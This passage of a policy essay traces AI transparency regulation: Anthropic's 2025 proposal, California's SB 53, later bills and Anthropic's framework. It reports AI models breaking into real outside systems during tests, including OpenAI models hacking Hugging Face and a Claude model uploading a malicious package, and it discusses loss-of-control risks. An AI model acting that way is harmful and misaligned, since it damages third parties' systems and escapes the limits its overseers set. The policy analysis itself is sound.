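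The largest AI safety incident of the year fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the incident anyway and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models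 under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies, and of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes the thrust of these allegations. A spokesman told Barmann (*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026) that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

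The caption of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. That supports the objection that Anthropic's proposed ban on false statements would add little, because lying about safety may already be an unfair business practice, or securities fraud if it misleads investors. The older laws can also do more in some respects. Bonta is asking for a court order to change OpenAI's conduct, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines.

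Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, whereas only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out a case that four advocacy groups brought against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies four days before Bonta sued. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) says the groups aim to halt further development.

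Anthropic's ban would still have helped employees. Without it, an engineer deciding whether to report a false certificate has to judge whether a safety document counts as a deceptive business practice, which is a legal question. The explicit ban, which Anthropic called a "clarification", would have made the answer obvious.

### Reports to an outside evaluator

Insiders may also take a concern to someone outside the company and the government. Suppose a safety researcher reports a weak safeguard to a nonprofit that tests the company's models. The company fires the researcher for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and the researcher replies that talking to the nonprofit was part of the job.

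The July proposal would probably not protect this researcher. The researcher reported a weak safeguard, but Anthropic wanted to outlaw lying about following the SDF. Section 1102.5 would not cover even a report of such a lie to the evaluator, because the evaluator is neither a government agency nor part of the company. If the researcher had instead told a manager or the attorney general about a false certification and been fired for it, the proposal would have given the researcher a case in California.

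SB 53 has the same limit on who can receive a report. Its demanding standard of proof would favour the researcher in a dispute over the company's motive, but only after the researcher showed that a protected report contributed to the dismissal.

Anthropic's 2026 framework comes closer to covering this case. It would protect good-faith reports to "other appropriate recipients" besides government, which could include an independent evaluator, and ban contracts that restrict such reports. It would also entitle evaluators to reasonable answers about a company's models and safeguards. The company could still argue that the evaluator didn't need to see the information, and a court would have to know what the researcher sent.

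## What became of it as an interim standard

Within three months of the July 2025 proposal, California had enacted a disclosure law much like it. Congress still had not passed one by early December 2026, and by then Anthropic was asking for much more than it had proposed.

### California and the states that followed

SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. State Senator Scott Wiener amended it on 8 July 2025, the day after Anthropic published its proposal, to add disclosure duties for the largest developers. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credits the state's working group on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom had convened in September 2024 after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. In its final report of 17 June, the group endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust,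 but verify". Wiener also presented the amendments as a way to write the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

No source shows that the July proposal influenced the bill. It is unlikely to have influenced the first version, since Wiener had the amendment ready a day after the post appeared. A simpler explanation for the similarity is that both texts draw on policies that large developers already had. Anthropic may well have influenced the bill in other ways, including through the stronger draft that Amodei later mentioned, but he has not said that draft was the July outline.

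Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, contrasting it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and repeating its argument that voluntary disclosure might not last. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

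The table compares the main duties of large developers under the proposal, the California law and Anthropic's later framework.

| | July 2025 outline | SB 53 | Advanced AI Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threats it must cover | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful autonomy | Similar, plus some cyberattacks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research |
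| Document with a new model | System card | Transparency report | System card, if the model is more capable or less well safeguarded |
| Models used only inside the company | Nothing | Confidential risk summaries for the state | Covered in risk reports if substantially riskier |
| Safety incidents | Nothing | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
| Outside evaluation | No | No | Yes, with a published review |
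| Power to stop a model | No | No | Several options |

SB 53's main additions are the incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use. A system card describes a model at the time of release, so it can't cover what goes wrong afterwards. Because the outline requires no card for internal models, a developer could use its most capable model for a year to write code and run experiments without publishing anything about it. Under SB 53, the state, but not the public, would receive a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use.

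In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the new law. The framework covers cyber offence, which the July outline had omitted, as well as sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic kept the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy that could go beyond the law. The penalty for breaking a published framework therefore presumably applies to the Frontier Compliance Framework. A promise that appears only in the RSP would remain voluntary, although a false statement about keeping it could still be illegal.

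New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. In June 2026, Amodei listed both among the transparency laws Anthropic had helped to pass, and he later called the Illinois law the strongest in the country. In a December 2026 post on X, which 凤凰网科技 published in Chinese translation, he argued that SB 53 had made it possible to pursue stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. This account favours his own strategy, but the Massachusetts proposal is consistent with it. The proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, and put Anthropic at odds with its competitors, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

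### Congress moves past disclosure

When Anthropic released its compliance framework, it also restated the July proposal, this time specifically as a federal standard, to make the rules consistent across the country. The restated list of risks still left out cyberattacks, although the compliance framework covered them.

Congress did not enact the proposal. The bills members proposed in 2026 were based on the idea that someone outside a company should check its work. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim, the bill would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices, and would subject those evaluators to standards or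 licensing.

In December 2026, Transformer described the three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. One was the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan had revised. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

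### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, released in June 2026, keeps the core of the July 2025 proposal and adds risk reports every six months, incident reports and security requirements.

The largest addition is outside evaluation. Within six months of the law's enactment, each covered developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator and give it access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. Anthropic acknowledged that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

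Anthropic also wanted governments to be able to block or deter the release of dangerous models, and offered a range of options for doing so. Under the main option, an agency could act when a developer had not completed the required reports, when the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or when an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. For example, if a developer gave its evaluator two days with a new model and then released it, the agency could seek a fine or bar further releases until the evaluator had done a proper assessment.

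One of the optional safeguards would considerably limit this power by stopping the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If a qualified evaluator with enough time and access wrongly passed a dangerous model, the agency would have no grounds to intervene, so it would matter a great deal who chose the evaluator.

The framework is narrower than the 2025 outline in two respects. It no longer lists chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, because Anthropic chose to concentrate on harms it considered severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. It would also require a system card only for generally released models that were materially more capable than earlier ones in a listed risk category, or had materially weaker safeguards. A model offered only to selected customers would not need a system card, though the risk report would cover it.

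Anthropic's position on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, also hardened. When it endorsed SB 53, it preferred federal rules to a "patchwork" of state ones. It now wanted Congress to leave state law in place unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework. Even then, Anthropic wanted the federal law to displace only state rules on the same functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and did not want complying with the federal law to protect a company from liability under state law.

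Anthropic's stated reason was that AI was advancing so fast that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Its main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei now thought the risks were clear enough to justify regulating frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to stop the use of any model that failed them.

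An interim standard is supposed to end roughly like that. But the danger that most persuaded Anthropic was cyberattacks, which its July 2025 list of dangers had left out.

### What the 2025 rules would have revealed about Claude

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

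The July 2025 outline would probably not have required Anthropic to disclose any of this. It does not require incident reports, and it would not have required a system card because a test is not a release. It also does not require a developer to promise in its SDF to keep test systems off the internet, though if Anthropic had made that promise, it could not have truthfully certified that it had kept it.

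SB 53 would probably not have helped much either. California decided that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere as similar but less severe.

More surprisingly, Anthropic's own 2026 framework might not have required an incident report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers stolen or maliciously altered model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception against the developer. On Anthropic's account, the Claude incidents involved none of these. Under the framework, the six-monthly risk report or an evaluator entitled to ask questions would more likely have revealed them.

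Anthropic disclosed the incidents without being legally required to. This is some evidence that voluntary disclosure works, but only for a company that wants to disclose. In the same September essay, Amodei conceded that although Anthropic's system cards and risk reports ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). To address this, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic immediately committed to doing so and urged governments to require the same of its competitors.

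### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

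To block the model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

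Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Hashim, writing in Transformer, added that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. But he preferred the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

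The attack on Hugging Face shows how high the threshold was. Amodei described the economic damage as minimal but feared that a more capable and equally misaligned group of AI agents could cause a catastrophe. Under the draft, an official who shared that fear would have had to show that the next disaster was imminent and would cause more than $1 billion in damage.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft, saying it represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework. This is fair for the court procedure, which the framework lists as an option, but much less so for preemption. The framework would override state law only in exchange for a rigorous federal regime, and the draft's regime was weak where the framework was most carefully written, such as on the independence of evaluators.

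Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, partly conceded this. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he promised to revise the preemption language so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He noted that the threshold came from California law but thought it was probably time to reconsider it. He defended a meaningful burden of proof for blocking a model as a protection against abuse, but accepted that it should not be so high that the government never used the power. Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He argued that the government should be able to take a model down first and go to court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible.

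### Clark and Amodei in late 2026

On the day the draft leaked, Jack Clark, by then Anthropic's head of public benefit, was in Bangkok, calling for robust regulation at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He compared letting AI companies operate without strong laws to driving a race car without brakes through the streets at night, and said his children's toys were more heavily regulated than AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). A year earlier, he had mainly wanted to force companies to publish more.

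In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors with less and less human involvement), and pacing the frontier as a whole. Disclosure, which had made up nearly all of the 2025 proposal, was only one part of this one.

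In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for the leaked draft. He wrote that Anthropic should not have made it look like a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. He admitted he had not read the draft, because he had never seen it as a serious attempt to pass a law. He promised that Anthropic would support his five principles, with federal rules serving mainly as a floor for the states.

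He still defended the idea behind the court procedure. He thought an agency with unlimited power to block models might become lax because nobody made it follow a disciplined process, while one that had to justify itself to a court tended to be more rigorous. This is plausible for an agency that has to approve every model, but less convincing for the draft. Under the draft, models went on sale unless Commerce sued, so an official could avoid a difficult case by doing nothing.

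### The case for stopping at disclosure

People can accept that the risks are serious and still prefer a light disclosure law. Their best argument is that nobody is yet qualified to judge which models are safe enough, and Anthropic nearly concedes this when it says that a mature system of independent evaluators "does not yet exist". A disclosure rule works without such evaluators. If it turns out to be misguided, it creates some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a mistaken order to block a model could delay medical research or leave defenders without a tool for finding vulnerabilities before attackers do.

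A power to block models can also be abused. Mowshowitz, who wants the government to have such a power, writes that it has in effect already used one against Claude Fable 5, in an ad hoc way that damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology. Under a new statute with vague criteria, an administration could likewise block the models of a company it disliked. But Mowshowitz argues that a formal power that could be quickly challenged in court would be better than an informal one.

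Opponents of any new law can also argue that existing laws still work. California used its general consumer protection and nuisance laws to sue OpenAI, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its own incidents. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, which can make regulation burdensome and ineffective. The Trump administration has called for the industry to police itself.

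These arguments are strongest against giving an agency wide discretion to block models. They are much weaker against outside evaluators, who can only examine a company's work and publish their opinion of it. The argument about information even supports using evaluators, because a regulator that knows too little would learn more from an independent review than from the company's own report.
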